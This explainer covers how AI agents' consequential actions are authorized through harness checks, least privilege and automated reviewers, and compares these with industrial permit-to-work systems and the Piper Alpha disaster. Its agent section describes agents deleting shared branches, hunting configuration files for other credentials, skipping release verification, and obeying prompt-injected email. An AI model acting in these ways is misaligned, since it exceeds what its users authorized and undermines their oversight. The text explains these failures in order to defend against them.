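# Authorization of high-impact actions by AI agents: permits, isolation and change review

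## What does it mean to authorize an AI agent's action?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, a program that generates text, chooses and carries out steps with software tools to reach a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent plans, acts, takes in the result and adjusts in a loop until the task is done or it needs something from a person. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an explainer from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, illustrates this with an expense claim. A user hands over the receipts from a business trip, and the agent transcribes each photograph, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and files the claim in the employer's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive before trying again, even though no programmer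 scripted that step.

Authorization is a decision, by someone or something entitled to make it, that a particular action may go ahead. Most of what an agent does is harmless, such as reading a file or searching for a word, but it can also wipe a database or send a payment. Authorization matters most for consequential actions like these, where a mistake would cause harm that is large, hard to reverse or borne by others.

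In ordinary software, the decision to authorize an action is closely tied to the choice of that action, because a person picks the command or a programmer fixed it in advance. The two are separate when an agent acts, since the user states a goal and the model picks the commands, their order and their details. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) describes each of those choices as an authorization decision that the user never sees.

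### From the model's output to an effect

A language model on its own can only produce output for other software to read. To let it act, a developer gives it descriptions of tools, each with a name, a purpose and the inputs it accepts. To use a tool, the model emits a structured request, called a tool call, that contains the tool's name and the input values. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, a page of Anthropic's technical documentation. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, receives each tool call and executes or refuses it.

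Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and copies of it can exist both on the programmer's machine and on a server the team shares. The model's first tool call might be a command to list the branches on the server. The harness checks the call against its rules, runs the command, and adds the list to the text the model reads next. The model then makes a second call, to delete every branch whose name matches a pattern. If the harness allows this call too, it runs the command with the programmer's credentials, the server accepts them, and the branches are deleted from the shared project. The server's reply goes back to the model, which either makes another call or reports that it has finished. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, documents the same process for its models in five steps: a request that lists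 the tools, a tool call from the model, execution by the application, a second request containing the output, and a final response or further calls.

Software can therefore still block an action after the model proposes it and before it takes effect. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, divides the harness and its model into eight layers, one of which covers the conditions under which a proposed action may become an external one. The harness can apply an allow rule, a standing instruction that lets a class of actions proceed without further approval. It can show an approval prompt, which stops the agent and asks a person to allow or refuse the next step. Or it can pass the call to an automated reviewer, a separate model that judges the action before it runs and can block it. Products combine these methods in different modes.

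Instructions to the model don't enforce limits the way a check in the harness does. Anthropic explains in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that the program enforces the permission rules, while written instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows. A line in the prompt such as "never delete shared branches" may well make a deletion less likely, but it doesn't block the agent from deleting one.

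The customer does not always control the gap, however. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic's own servers run the operation, and it has usually finished by the time the customer's software receives a record of it. The customer therefore cannot approve each search, and can only decide beforehand whether to enable the tool.

### Capability, access, instruction and authorization

The branch example comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which adapts it from the company's internal log of agent incidents. A user asked for a clean-up, and the agent listed the remote branches, constructed a pattern and issued the delete command. The agent had the *capability*, since it could compose a working command, and *access*, since its credentials allowed the deletion. It also had an *instruction*, since the user had asked for a clean-up that the deletion might serve. But it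 lacked *authorization*, because nobody entitled to approve the deletion of those branches had done so. Anthropic gives three reasons for blocking such an action: the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

Access is the easiest of these to mistake for authorization, because conventional software often treats a valid credential as sufficient. In another case from the same log, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Any token it found might well have worked, but it might equally have belonged to a different task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that the security question is whether the right party has authorized the specific action, within the intended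 scope, and that possession of a credential does not answer it. A typical credential permits sending email but has no field for the recipient, content or purpose. Similarly, having a tool available does not mean an agent is allowed to use it in every way. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes between what an agent can invoke and what it may invoke.

Both "capability" and "authorization" have more than one meaning in this field. In older computer security, a "capability" is an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use some object, so it is a form of access. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for checking agents' tool calls, follows that tradition. The glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, defines "authorization" as a right to access a resource, as the act of granting such a right, and as a senior official's decision to let a whole system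 operate and to accept the risk. Here, "capability" has its everyday meaning, and "authorization" always means a decision about a particular action.

Instruction is harder to separate from authorization, because asking for a result often authorizes the ordinary means to it. Someone who hires a plumber to fix a leak does not expect to approve each turn of the wrench. If the owner of a branch tells an agent to delete that branch by name, the instruction is the authorization. An instruction falls short in two situations. The first is when its wording does not cover the action. A user who writes "triage these tickets" has expressed a goal, as Surapani and colleagues observe, and the model infers a chain of operations that no machine can check against those words. The second is when the person asking is not entitled to decide. A user may request something that the organization running the agent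 forbids, or something that affects other people's property. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster, which could have been a colleague's.

Anthropic's automated reviewer treats anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, even if it is related to the user's goal. Applying this rule to every step would be unworkable. Anthropic exempts file reading and edits inside the project folder, and concedes in *Trustworthy agents in practice* that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful. The strict rule is justified where a wrong guess would do serious damage.

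Organizations have long tolerated employees being able to do more than they are allowed to do. A bookkeeper may be able to pay any invoice but still refrain from paying a doubtful one. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) attributes this restraint to professional obligation, supervision and the prospect of losing a job or a reputation, and notes that software agents face none of these in the way people do. Training can partly substitute for them. Anthropic rewards Claude for pausing in ambiguous situations, and reports that Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. This tendency is useful, but the number of pauses doesn't show whether the agent paused before the actions that mattered. More of the restraint on agents therefore has to come from external controls.

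### Least privilege

The oldest remedy is to narrow the access. In their 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder stated the principle of least privilege: every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. NIST's *least privilege* entry still defines the term in nearly the same way. If the agent in the branch example had held credentials only for the programmer's own machine, the team's branches would have survived the misunderstanding.

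The same paper also sets out the principle of complete mediation, under which the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

Both principles are harder to apply to agents than to the programs of 1975. To apply least privilege, someone must know in advance which privileges the job needs, but an agent's needs depend on a plan it has not yet chosen. Wei and Xiong describe an agent that must draft a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted analysis service. Even if an administrator granted only the privileges needed for the second plan, they would be excessive, because the first plan does not require disclosing the records. By this reasoning, the choice of plan needs to be controlled as well as each call. Otherwise,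 privileges granted at the start will tend to be either unsafe or insufficient for the work. Just-in-time access, which Surapani and colleagues discuss, eases the problem by issuing a privilege only when a specific action needs it, but someone or something must then judge the action.

### The three parts of an authorization regime

Some jobs need dangerous access even after an administrator has removed every unnecessary permission. Controls for these jobs have to include permission for the specific action, isolation of whatever the action could harm, and review of changes to the agent or its surroundings. Refineries, chemical works and offshore platforms have a practice for each: the permit to work, the isolation of plant, and management of change. They use all three because a permit can be wrong or go unread, isolation keeps the equipment harmless when that happens, and a change to the plant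 can make both the permit and the isolation out of date without anyone noticing. These practices work only if people follow them, as the loss of the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 showed.

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes a permit as a document that states exactly what work will be done and when, and which parts are safe, and that is signed by the people who will do the job. It also warns that issuing a permit does not by itself make a job safe. An equivalent permit for an AI agent would, for example, let it delete three named branches this afternoon, whereas an ordinary credential gives it ongoing permission to delete.

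Isolation means separating equipment or systems from what could cause harm, so that a mistaken order has no effect. In a plant, this might be a locked valve. For the coding agent, it might be a copy of the project with no connection to the team's server, or credentials that the server won't accept for deletions. Isolation works even if the model, the user and the reviewer all misjudge the action.

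The need to review changes is less obvious, because a software agent can change without anyone installing a new version. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains tools for email, files or payments. It can then do more although nobody has deployed new code, and they recommend that any such addition require fresh approval. Changes in an agent's surroundings matter too. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose owners tested it under assumptions about how far and how fast prices move. A severe market disruption can remove the grounds for trusting the agent even though its model, tools and credentials stay the same.

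An agent's authority can also change after an action is authorized but before it takes effect. In Shajari's example, an order is authorized under version 41 of the agent's authority and then waits in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence leads to a lower trading limit, and the version moves to 42. A program that still treats the order as approved will act on an outdated authorization. Shajari proposes comparing the version numbers at the point where the order takes effect and rejecting the order if its version is out of date. Shajari tested this only in simulated trading, so the result shows that such a check can be built but provides little evidence of how much harm it would prevent in practice.

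### Why an agent might take a harmful action

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons. The first is overeagerness, in which the agent exceeds its instructions while trying to help. After a software release failed a preliminary check, one agent tried again with an option that skips verification. The second is honest mistake, in which the agent treats a shared resource as a test copy, or another person's branch as its own.

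The third is hostile instructions in something the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. An email in a user's inbox might tell the agent to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. The sender has no right to read that inbox, but the agent does, so if it complies, the sender has used the user's authority to get the messages. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorization, a variant of the confused deputy problem.

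The fourth is that the model pursues a goal of its own. When Anthropic introduced its automated reviewer, it wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests each model for it before release. That observation was about the models of the time and may not hold for later ones.

An authorization regime should work regardless of which of these causes is behind an action. The cause is often impossible to tell when the decision is made. An overeager deletion, for example, involves no hostile reasoning and looks like sensible problem-solving taken one step too far. The deletion does the same damage whatever its cause, and blocking it prevents that damage. Anthropic makes this argument for its reviewer, but acknowledges that it tuned the reviewer to the first two causes, for which it had examples from internal testing.

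Some controls depend more than others on why an agent attempts an unauthorized action. A clear instruction, or a refusal with a reason, can be enough for an agent that has merely overreached or misunderstood, but it is a weak barrier to an agent following an attacker's text or a purpose of its own, which may look for another route to the same end. *AGENTCAP* attributes this weakness to a design in which tool-using agents both propose and authorize actions, two steps that used to be separate, so that any failure to follow instructions becomes a security breach. Surapani and colleagues assume only that models are unreliable judges of their own authority, not that they are malicious. Their practical rule is that the model's output is an input to the authorization decision and never the decision itself.

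## How does a permit-to-work system operate, and how did it fail on Piper Alpha?

Process plants have long required one person to propose a dangerous job and another to authorize it. The permit passes between the two, but it must also reach people who took no part in the decision, such as an operator on the next shift who wants the equipment back in service. On Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, the night shift did not know about a permit that the day shift had suspended a few hours earlier, and the fire that followed killed 167 men.

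A permit-to-work system is the procedure by which staff request, issue, display, suspend, hand over and close permits. The standard British description is HSE's *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* (HSG250, 2005), written for the petroleum, chemical and allied industries, mainly with paper forms in mind. It was published seventeen years after the Piper Alpha disaster and includes several of its lessons, so it helps to explain what went wrong, but it was not the standard that the platform's managers had to meet in 1988.

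### The life of a permit

Suppose a pump that moves flammable liquid has a worn seal. The supervisor who wants the seal replaced *requests* a permit, giving the pump's identification number, its location, the task and its limits. Precise details keep the crew from opening the wrong pump or doing work that nobody has assessed. *Permit to Work Systems*, HSE's guidance for inspectors and site operators, lists wrong information about the job among the common failures.

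The next step is the *hazard assessment*. Plant operators know what is in the pipes and at what pressure, and the workers know what hazards the job will add, such as sparks from a grinder. The permit has to record both kinds of hazard. In *Why are permit to work systems important?*, HSE warns that a permit cannot replace a proper risk assessment, although it can bring the assessment to where the work happens.

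The assessment determines the *precautions*, and for a pump the main one is *isolation*. An electrician cuts the power, and an operator closes the valves on either side and drains the liquid between them. A passer-by can open a closed valve, so careful operators also lock it and hang a tag on it. Because a closed valve can also leak, the crew may unbolt a joint in the pipe and insert a spade, a solid metal plate that blocks the flow even if somebody opens the valve. Each person who isolates the equipment signs for what they did, often on a separate certificate whose number goes on the permit.

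Two people then sign the permit. The *issuing authority*, who is responsible for the plant, signs to confirm that the isolations and other precautions are in place, and sets when the permit expires. The *performing authority*, who leads the crew, signs to accept the permit and confirm that the crew understands the job, its hazards and its limits. Requiring both signatures is meant to stop either person from assuming that the other has dealt with a hazard.

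Staff *display* one copy of the permit at the work site to remind the crew of the job's limits, and another in the control room to warn operators not to start a pump that somebody has opened. If another job affects the same equipment, the two permits *cross-reference* each other. Otherwise, a supervisor who closes the first job may remove an isolation that still protects the second.

Jobs often stop before they are finished because a spare part is missing, an alarm sounds or the shift ends. The issuing authority can then *suspend* the permit, recording the condition of the plant and how it affects other work. A suspended permit remains open. The pump may still be in pieces, so its isolations must stay in place, and the crew may resume only after the issuing authority has checked the site and renewed the permit.

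If the pause runs past the end of a shift, the outgoing staff have to tell the incoming staff about the half-finished job. BTW Media's analysis of the disaster summarizes HSE's advice on *shift handover*: the outgoing staff prepare the information, both shifts discuss it, preferably face to face, and the incoming staff check it for themselves. New supervisors also sign the permit to show that they know the hazards and have confirmed that the plant is still safe to work on.

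When the new seal is in, the permit goes through *hand-back*. The performing authority signs that the work is complete. The issuing authority checks the equipment and signs that it is fit to return to service, and the production staff take back control of it. This step catches problems such as a forgotten tool, a missing guard or a part still in the workshop. After staff have removed the isolations and tested the pump, *cancellation* closes the permit so that nobody can do further work under it.

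### 6 July 1988

Occidental Petroleum operated Piper Alpha, one of a group of linked platforms, about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. Besides oil, the platform produced natural gas, which yielded a liquid called condensate, mainly propane. Two pumps, A and B, could inject the condensate into the oil export line. Normally one ran while the other was on standby.

On the morning of 6 July, the day shift had pump A out of service because its drive coupling was vibrating badly and it was due for two-yearly maintenance. *"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990) describes the evidence about what happened next. Sylvester-Evans managed the Aberdeen office of Cremer & Warner, the engineering firm that investigated the disaster for the Crown, and wrote before the public inquiry had reported. Staff took out a permit for the pump. According to the Crown's closing submission,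 they had probably isolated it electrically and mechanically but had not inserted a spade.

A separate crew took out a second permit, for work on PSV-504, the pressure safety valve that protected pump A by releasing liquid if the pressure rose too high. It was the last such valve on the platform still to be recertified, and it was convenient to remove it while the pump was out of use. *Process Safety*, a review from the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), counts three jobs on the pump that day because it treats the routine maintenance and the coupling repair as separate. The night shift knew about the maintenance and the coupling repair but not about the valve work.

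The crew removed the valve in the early afternoon and almost certainly covered the open pipe with a blind flange, a solid disc that bolts over the end. They did not test whether the flange would hold pressure. The valve passed inspection in the workshop, but the crew could not refit it before the shift ended at 18.00. Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018) attributes this to a lack of lifting equipment. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a condensed version of the inquiry report, adds that the crew decided against working overtime. They suspended the permit and left the job for the morning.

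Pump B tripped at about 21.45, and the night shift could not restart it. The gas plant was still producing condensate, which began to build up in a vessel upstream of the pumps. Macleod and Richardson point out in *Piper Alpha* that pump A must have looked like a sensible alternative, because work on its coupling had not begun and the fault was not especially serious. A production supervisor collected the pump's permit from the control room and signed it off so that the pump could go back into service. The maintenance supervisor signed it a little later, but neither of them took account of the missing valve.

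To restart the pump, the operators had to restore its electricity and open the valves on either side of it. Once somebody had reconnected the valves' air supply, pressing a button would open them. Condensate could then reach the pipe where PSV-504 had been. The inquiry concluded that as little as 30 kg escaped past the blind flange in about thirty seconds. Sylvester-Evans had earlier estimated 45 kg. Both amounts are tiny for a platform of that size. Gas alarms sounded, and survivors remembered hearing a high-pitched screech before the gas exploded at about 22.00.

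### From a leak to 167 deaths

The permit system helps to explain the leak, but a 30 kg leak need not have destroyed the platform. The walls around the gas compressors could resist fire but not an explosion. The blast broke through them, wrecked the control room and ruptured pipes in the neighbouring oil module. Two linked platforms, Tartan and Claymore, kept pumping oil for forty minutes to an hour, and some of it flowed backwards onto Piper Alpha and fed the fire. At about 22.20 the heat burst a high-pressure gas line from Tartan, which released about three tonnes of gas a second. Two more gas lines failed within the next hour.

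No water from the platform's own fire system reached the flames. Its pumps could start automatically, but Occidental's staff switched them to manual whenever divers were in the sea, for fear that the intakes would drag a diver in. Diving was so frequent that this temporary precaution was in force most of the time. Other platforms disabled automatic starting only while a diver was working close to an intake. After the explosion on Piper Alpha, nobody could get through the smoke to start the pumps by hand. Water might have cooled the gas lines and delayed their rupture, although many of the sprinkler heads were blocked with scale.

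Most of the off-duty men waited in the accommodation block for instructions, but none came, and helicopters could not land to rescue them. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, as did two members of a rescue boat's crew. Smoke inhalation killed 109 of the victims.

### How certain is the cause?

A week after the disaster, the government appointed Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to lead a public inquiry. It sat for 180 days and heard some 260 witnesses, but it had little physical evidence because most of the platform lay on the sea bed, 140 metres down, and the authorities judged it impractical to recover the equipment. Nobody who had seen the gas cloud or the explosion inside the compressor module survived. Cullen therefore decided the cause on the balance of probabilities, the civil court standard, under which a finding need only be more likely than not. According to BTW Media, prosecutors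 decided in 1991 not to bring criminal charges, which would have needed proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The inquiry considered several rival explanations. One was that liquid entered a gas compressor and broke it apart, but the Crown argued that the evidence ruled this out. Another involved hydrates, ice-like solids that form when water and gas mix under pressure. Between about 16.00 and 20.00 that day, a repair had halved the supply of methanol, which prevents hydrates. Hydrates might then have tripped pump B and blocked the pipework beyond its own safety valve, which could have burst during an attempted restart. The Crown accepted that this was technically possible, but it required a complicated chain of events, and the survivors' evidence was against it. A third was that a mixture of air and condensate ignited inside the relief pipe and dislodged a flange that the crew had fitted properly.

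These doubts affect the account of the leak more than that of the permits. Whatever exploded, two supervisors had signed a pump back into service while its safety valve was missing, and the inquiry had ample evidence of how that happened. Macleod and Richardson even see an advantage in the uncertainty, because companies that trusted their own permit systems might have ignored the rest of the report if Cullen had conclusively blamed one flange.

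### The steps that should have caught the error

**Cross-reference.** The permits for the pump and for its valve did not mention each other. A cross-reference was probably the easiest of the missing safeguards to add, since one line on the pump's permit would have led the supervisors to the valve job just as they were about to release the pump. Its absence also undermined the isolation, because the valve crew also needed pump A to stay out of service, yet the night shift could undo the pump's isolation after closing only the pump's permit.

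**Display and suspension.** Accounts differ on where the valve permit was that night. In many retellings, it was left on a desk in the control room. Sylvester-Evans reports that it was returned to the control room, apparently during the shift change, and that staff normally filed suspended permits in the Safety Office. The Center for Chemical Process Safety also reports that a supervisor returned it to the control room, and thinks the two permits probably ended up separated, one in each office. These versions are consistent if the crew handed the permit in at the control room and it was later filed in the Safety Office. No account shows exactly when it moved.

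Searching the control room or the Safety Office might not have helped much. The control room kept active permits in pigeonholes arranged by area of the platform. The pump was one level below its safety valve, so their permits belonged in different pigeonholes even while both jobs were under way. The Safety Office filed suspended permits by trade, so, as Macleod and Richardson observe, an operator who checked there would not have found them sorted by location either. In neither room could an operator see every open job that affected pump A in one place.

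**Sign-off and inspection.** Occidental's procedure required maintenance and production staff to meet at the end of a job or shift, inspect the site and sign the permit together. But the production operators were busy with their own handover then, and in practice maintenance staff signed alone and left the permit in the control room or the Safety Office. A joint visit to the valve's position would have shown a production operator the gap in the pipework. They would have had to go beyond the pump, because the valve's position was about 8 metres above it and 15 metres away, and the flange was hard to see from below.

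Production and maintenance both signed the later sign-off of pump A's permit, as a good procedure requires, but the two men apparently relied on the same incomplete information. A second signature protects against one person's carelessness, but it helps much less when neither signatory knows a relevant fact.

At shift handover, the outgoing and incoming crews discussed pump A but not its safety valve, and neither the control room log nor the maintenance log mentioned the valve. The lead production operators did not go through suspended permits at shift change. This was a familiar weakness. One member of staff told the inquiry, "It was a surprise when you found out some things which were going on."

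**Isolation.** Nobody had locked the valves on either side of pump A, inserted a spade or used double block and bleed (two closed valves with an open vent between them). The inquiry spent much time on whether the staff had shut the pump down for routine maintenance or for the coupling repair, because some of them would have isolated it differently for each job. The degree of protection seems to have depended on who was doing the job and how they classified it.

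SPE concludes that a spade would have prevented the disaster. With one in place, condensate could not have reached the flange, whatever the night shift believed about the state of the pump. To remove the spade, someone would have had to unbolt the pipe, which takes time and is likely to make people ask why. A lock would have been weaker if its key had gone with the pump's permit, because the supervisors would have released it along with everything else. A separate lock for the valve job, with the key held until that job was finished, would have stopped them.

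**Leaving the work safe.** Even with all these omissions, the flange might have held if the contractor's crew had tightened it fully and tested it under pressure. Their failure to do so mattered in court. *Caledonia North Sea Limited against British Telecommunications Plc and linked appeals*, an account by the law firm CMS of later litigation over compensation, describes a general consensus that the contractor had caused the incident. That may be a fair basis for dividing the compensation, but it is a weak explanation of the accident, because a platform should not depend on one temporary cover when its own staff are free to put pressure behind it.

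### Cullen's four questions

Cullen found that the permit procedure was inadequate, that staff did not comply with it and had not been adequately trained in it, and that nobody monitored it.

The procedure was inadequate because it did not reliably link related jobs or show the night shift which equipment was unavailable. It also did not require locks on isolation valves. Better compliance alone would not have fixed these faults, because a crew could have filled in both forms correctly and still left them in different places for the next shift.

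Staff did not comply with it either. Signatures and gas test results were often missing, and supervisors left permits on the control room desk when they should have returned them in person. The inquiry report found that people "knowingly and flagrantly disregarded" the procedure. In a 2013 speech reported in Flight Safety Australia's *Fire and fury*, Cullen said the system was inadequate to begin with and that staff had "habitually and frequently departed from" it. The shortcuts all arose because the procedure required two groups to meet and inspect equipment at the busiest time of the day, and they found a way to work without meeting.

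On training, Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported Cullen's finding that Occidental had not done enough to ensure an effective permit system. People had learned much of what they knew about permits informally from colleagues, and what they learned already no longer matched the written procedure. BTW Media adds that some crew leaders received their permits without the face-to-face explanation that should have come with them.

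Weak monitoring explains why the other faults lasted. The lead safety operator checked the permit system but reported no problems. Managers did not examine it independently and took the lack of reported problems as evidence that it was working. They "knew that things were going all right", in words the Center for Chemical Process Safety quotes from the inquiry. But managers would also have received no reports of problems if the people checking the permits had stopped noticing omissions. A manager can tell whether this has happened only by comparing some permits with the equipment they describe.

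On 7 September 1987, ten months before the disaster, a contract rigger died in an accident on Piper Alpha that exposed faults in both the permit system and the shift handover. The company pleaded guilty in legal proceedings but did not substantially improve the permits. Early in 1988, a senior maintenance technician raised concerns about the permit system at a meeting at corporate headquarters. Despite both warnings, managers gave more weight to the absence of complaints from the platform's own checks.

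### The recommendations and the safety case

The government published Cullen's report, with 106 recommendations, on 12 November 1990. Those on permits closely reflected the events of 6 July. Cullen recommended that permit systems require staff to lock and tag isolation valves, and that a permit and its isolations stay in force until the work is complete enough for the equipment to return to operation. He also recommended that companies display all issued permits in an orderly way, where production staff can easily see which equipment is under maintenance.

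Cullen favoured making permit systems more alike in matters such as the colours of forms and how long a permit stays valid, which helps contractors who move between platforms. But he considered standardizing the systems across the industry neither necessary nor practicable, as a minister later told Parliament in an answer recorded in Hansard's *Offshore Installations*.

The larger change was in who had to show that a platform was safe. Offshore law had been prescriptive, meaning that it set detailed requirements and government inspectors checked whether companies met them. Macleod and Richardson identify two weaknesses in this approach: rules cannot cover every danger, so some go unaddressed, and companies grow complacent when they believe that rules and inspectors will keep them safe. Government inspections of Piper Alpha had not exposed the obvious defects in its permit system.

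Cullen recommended goal-setting rules instead, under which the law states the result and the company must work out how to achieve it and demonstrate that it has. The main document is the safety case, in which the company running an installation shows that it has identified the major hazards and reduced the risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that further reductions would cost far more than they were worth. The company must also describe the management system that keeps the risks low, including its permit system, and show that the crew would have a refuge in which to survive until they could escape.

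In 1991, responsibility for offshore safety passed from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to HSE. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1992. Under them, the regulator assesses each safety case and decides whether to accept it, but the company stays responsible for what happens on the platform.

A company can write a good safety case while its crews take the same shortcuts as before, so Cullen insisted that audits examine what people do as well as what the procedure tells them to do. When his report came out, the secretary general of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations*, warned companies against treating the permit system as a "charm". Practice has improved unevenly since then. Thirty years after the disaster, Loss Prevention Bulletin found that most permit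 systems generally worked as designed, but that hand-back signatures were commonly incomplete and crews did not always lock the valves they had closed.

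## How well do permits work in ordinary plants?

Piper Alpha was an extreme case, and a single disaster is weak evidence about permits for ordinary jobs such as replacing a gasket or cleaning a tank. The best-known broader study is *Dangerous Maintenance*, a 1987 HSE report on accidents in Britain's chemical industry. According to Riley and Weyman's *A Survey of Permit-to-Work Systems and Forms* (1995), its main finding was that about 30% of reported incidents involved maintenance, and that in about a fifth of those the permit system was inadequate or missing. Permit problems therefore played a part in roughly 6% of all reported incidents.

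The share of accidents related to maintenance varies widely between sources. A 1998 notice of an HSE leaflet gives it as a third, and CCPS's *Temporary Isolation of Relief Devices* as two-thirds, though that figure may come from a different survey. In *More Effective Permit-to-Work Systems*, Iliffe, Chung and Kletz found a little over 700 maintenance accidents among 5,000 in an Institution of Chemical Engineers database, or about 14%.

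None of these figures measures how many accidents permits prevent. To measure that, a researcher would need to know how many jobs crews completed safely under permits, and how often similar jobs went wrong without them. If permits stopped nine of every ten accidents that would otherwise have happened, the tenth would still be recorded as a permit failure. Companies also tend to use permits for their most dangerous work, so even an excellent system would appear in many accident reports. HSE's category combines accidents under bad permits, which count against the system, with accidents on jobs that had no permit, which may be a reason to introduce one.

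Later counts have the same limitation. In *Contribution of Permit to Work to Process Safety Accident*, Yan, Siong and colleagues (2017) sorted about 600 accidents from 1990 to 2015 by cause and found permit failures in 118 of them. They argue that permits deserve more study because the share of accidents involving permit failures did not fall over two decades. But that share would stay level even if permits improved, as long as accidents from other causes became rarer at the same pace.

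### What HSE found inside the plants

Inspections give a more direct view of the permits themselves. *Management of Safety*, a 1992 paper by Scott, reports two HSE surveys. The first covered small and medium-sized chemical plants in 1989. Two-thirds of the companies did not monitor their permit systems in practice, and two-thirds did not identify hazards adequately. Nearly half handled isolation poorly, and a quarter of the permits did not deal properly with hand-back. For the second survey, inspectors visited 137 factories in the year to March 1992 and found that over 60% of the companies still did not audit their systems effectively. Scott thought that practice had improved in recent years but that most companies still fell well short of a satisfactory standard.

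Riley and Weyman, who worked at HSE's laboratory, studied how permits operated from day to day. They conducted 50 interviews across 19 companies with fewer than 250 staff each, speaking to the fitters who worked under permits, the supervisors who issued them and the managers who ran the system. They promised confidentiality and let people answer in their own words. They also collected a sample permit from each site.

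Almost all the permit forms had space for a description of the job, the identity of the equipment and the precautions, but only 20% had a section for identifying hazards. Supervisors often identified hazards in their heads, so how well they did it depended on what they knew and remembered. Some wrote "gloves and goggles" on every permit without much thought about the job, and others specified more protection than the job needed, sometimes to avoid blame if something went wrong. A fitter who received such a permit knew what to wear but did not necessarily know which hazards the protection was for.

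The entries on the forms could be just as vague. One permit gave the location as the east side of a building, and some described the job only as "maintenance work". In 70% of responses, people said their permits did not address how one job might affect another, a weakness that contributed to the Piper Alpha disaster. Although 17 of the 19 companies provided for hand-back on their forms, staff often skipped it, and some fitters went home with permits in their pockets.

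Delay was the most common complaint, raised by 40% of those interviewed. At most sites, workers had trouble finding someone with the authority to issue a permit. Riley and Weyman briefly mention permits "catching up" with the work, meaning that they were issued after the crew had started. They give no figure for how often this happened, and they found little evidence that managers pressed crews to start without a permit. A permit issued after the work has begun comes too late to prompt a hazard assessment.

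A permit can also come too early. Iliffe and colleagues note that supervisors often issued permits in a batch each morning for work that started hours or days later. They cite a 1989 explosion at a polyethylene plant that killed 23 people. Operators had prepared the equipment for repair several days before the maintenance team was ready. In the meantime, somebody reconnected the air supply to a valve, removed its lockout device and opened the valve. Timing was only one of several faults, as the plant also relied on a single valve for isolation.

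Of those interviewed, 92% thought training on permits was important, but 34% had received none. Riley and Weyman also asked what fitters would do if the work turned out to differ from what the permit described. Among the fitters, 53% said they would check with a supervisor if unsure, while 35% said they would probably carry on and do what was needed. Few supervisors or managers expected fitters to carry on. The paper does not give the number of fitters, but the percentages would fit nine and six people out of 17, so the 35% should not be read as an estimate for the whole industry. The answers do show that managers could believe a permit limited the work while some of the fitters doing it did not treat it as a limit.

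### Permits for changing light bulbs

Five of the 19 companies avoided deciding which jobs needed a permit by requiring one for everything, including changing light bulbs and minor work in offices. Riley and Weyman warn that workers then come to see permits as an obstruction rather than a safety precaution. They recommend written procedures for routine, low-risk jobs, and permits only for work that needs individual assessment.

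Scott adds that when a permit issuer receives many trivial requests, the dangerous ones no longer stand out and the issuer has less time to ask what could go wrong with them. The same concern applies to approval prompts that interrupt an AI agent's user over harmless steps.

The argument for restricting permits is plausible, but neither paper compares accidents at plants that require permits for every job with accidents at plants that require them only for some. Restricting permits also carries a risk. Riley and Weyman describe jobs that look routine but differ in some important detail, which a fitter following the usual procedure may miss. They suggest procedures for such jobs partly because fitters are unlikely to study a permit they have seen many times before. A plant that removes the permit still needs some way to detect when a familiar job has changed.

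### What insurers saw two decades later

*Permits Around the World*, a 2012 review by Barrett and Scott, two engineers at an insurance consultancy, covers about 90 oil, gas and petrochemical sites in many countries. (This Doug Scott is not the author of the HSE paper.) Barrett and Scott found many of the same faults at these larger and more hazardous plants, which suggests that the faults were not peculiar to small British companies in the early 1990s. They also found no clear relation between the quality of a permit system and how industrialized the country was.

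Some sites did not require hand-back signatures, and others often ignored the rule requiring them. In one case, a maintenance crew returned a pump to production with a drain hose still attached and its valve open. When operators filled the pump, hydrocarbon escaped near a team at work. Checklists of precautions sometimes seemed to have been ticked without thought, and at some sites the only precaution on any permit was an instruction to "work safely".

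Isolation practices also varied. In some areas, the surveyors commonly found electrical breakers with a warning tag but no lock. Rules requiring staff to lock valves closed were much less common than rules for electrical locks, although the best systems had them. Many permits still did not cross-reference their supporting isolation certificates.

Audits often missed such problems because the auditors looked only at the forms. One company was proud of how many audits it had done and seemed unconcerned that a high proportion of the permits were defective. Companies also tended to file only one copy of each permit, without the isolation certificates, which made it hard to check afterwards whether hand-back had happened.

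Barrett and Scott give few percentages, and their surveyors could rarely see more than one or two jobs during a visit. Their review is therefore better evidence that these faults persisted than of how common they were. They conclude that a simple system will often be enough if managers run and audit it well, and that a sophisticated system could make a plant less safe if managers introduce it badly.

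### Would electronic permits help?

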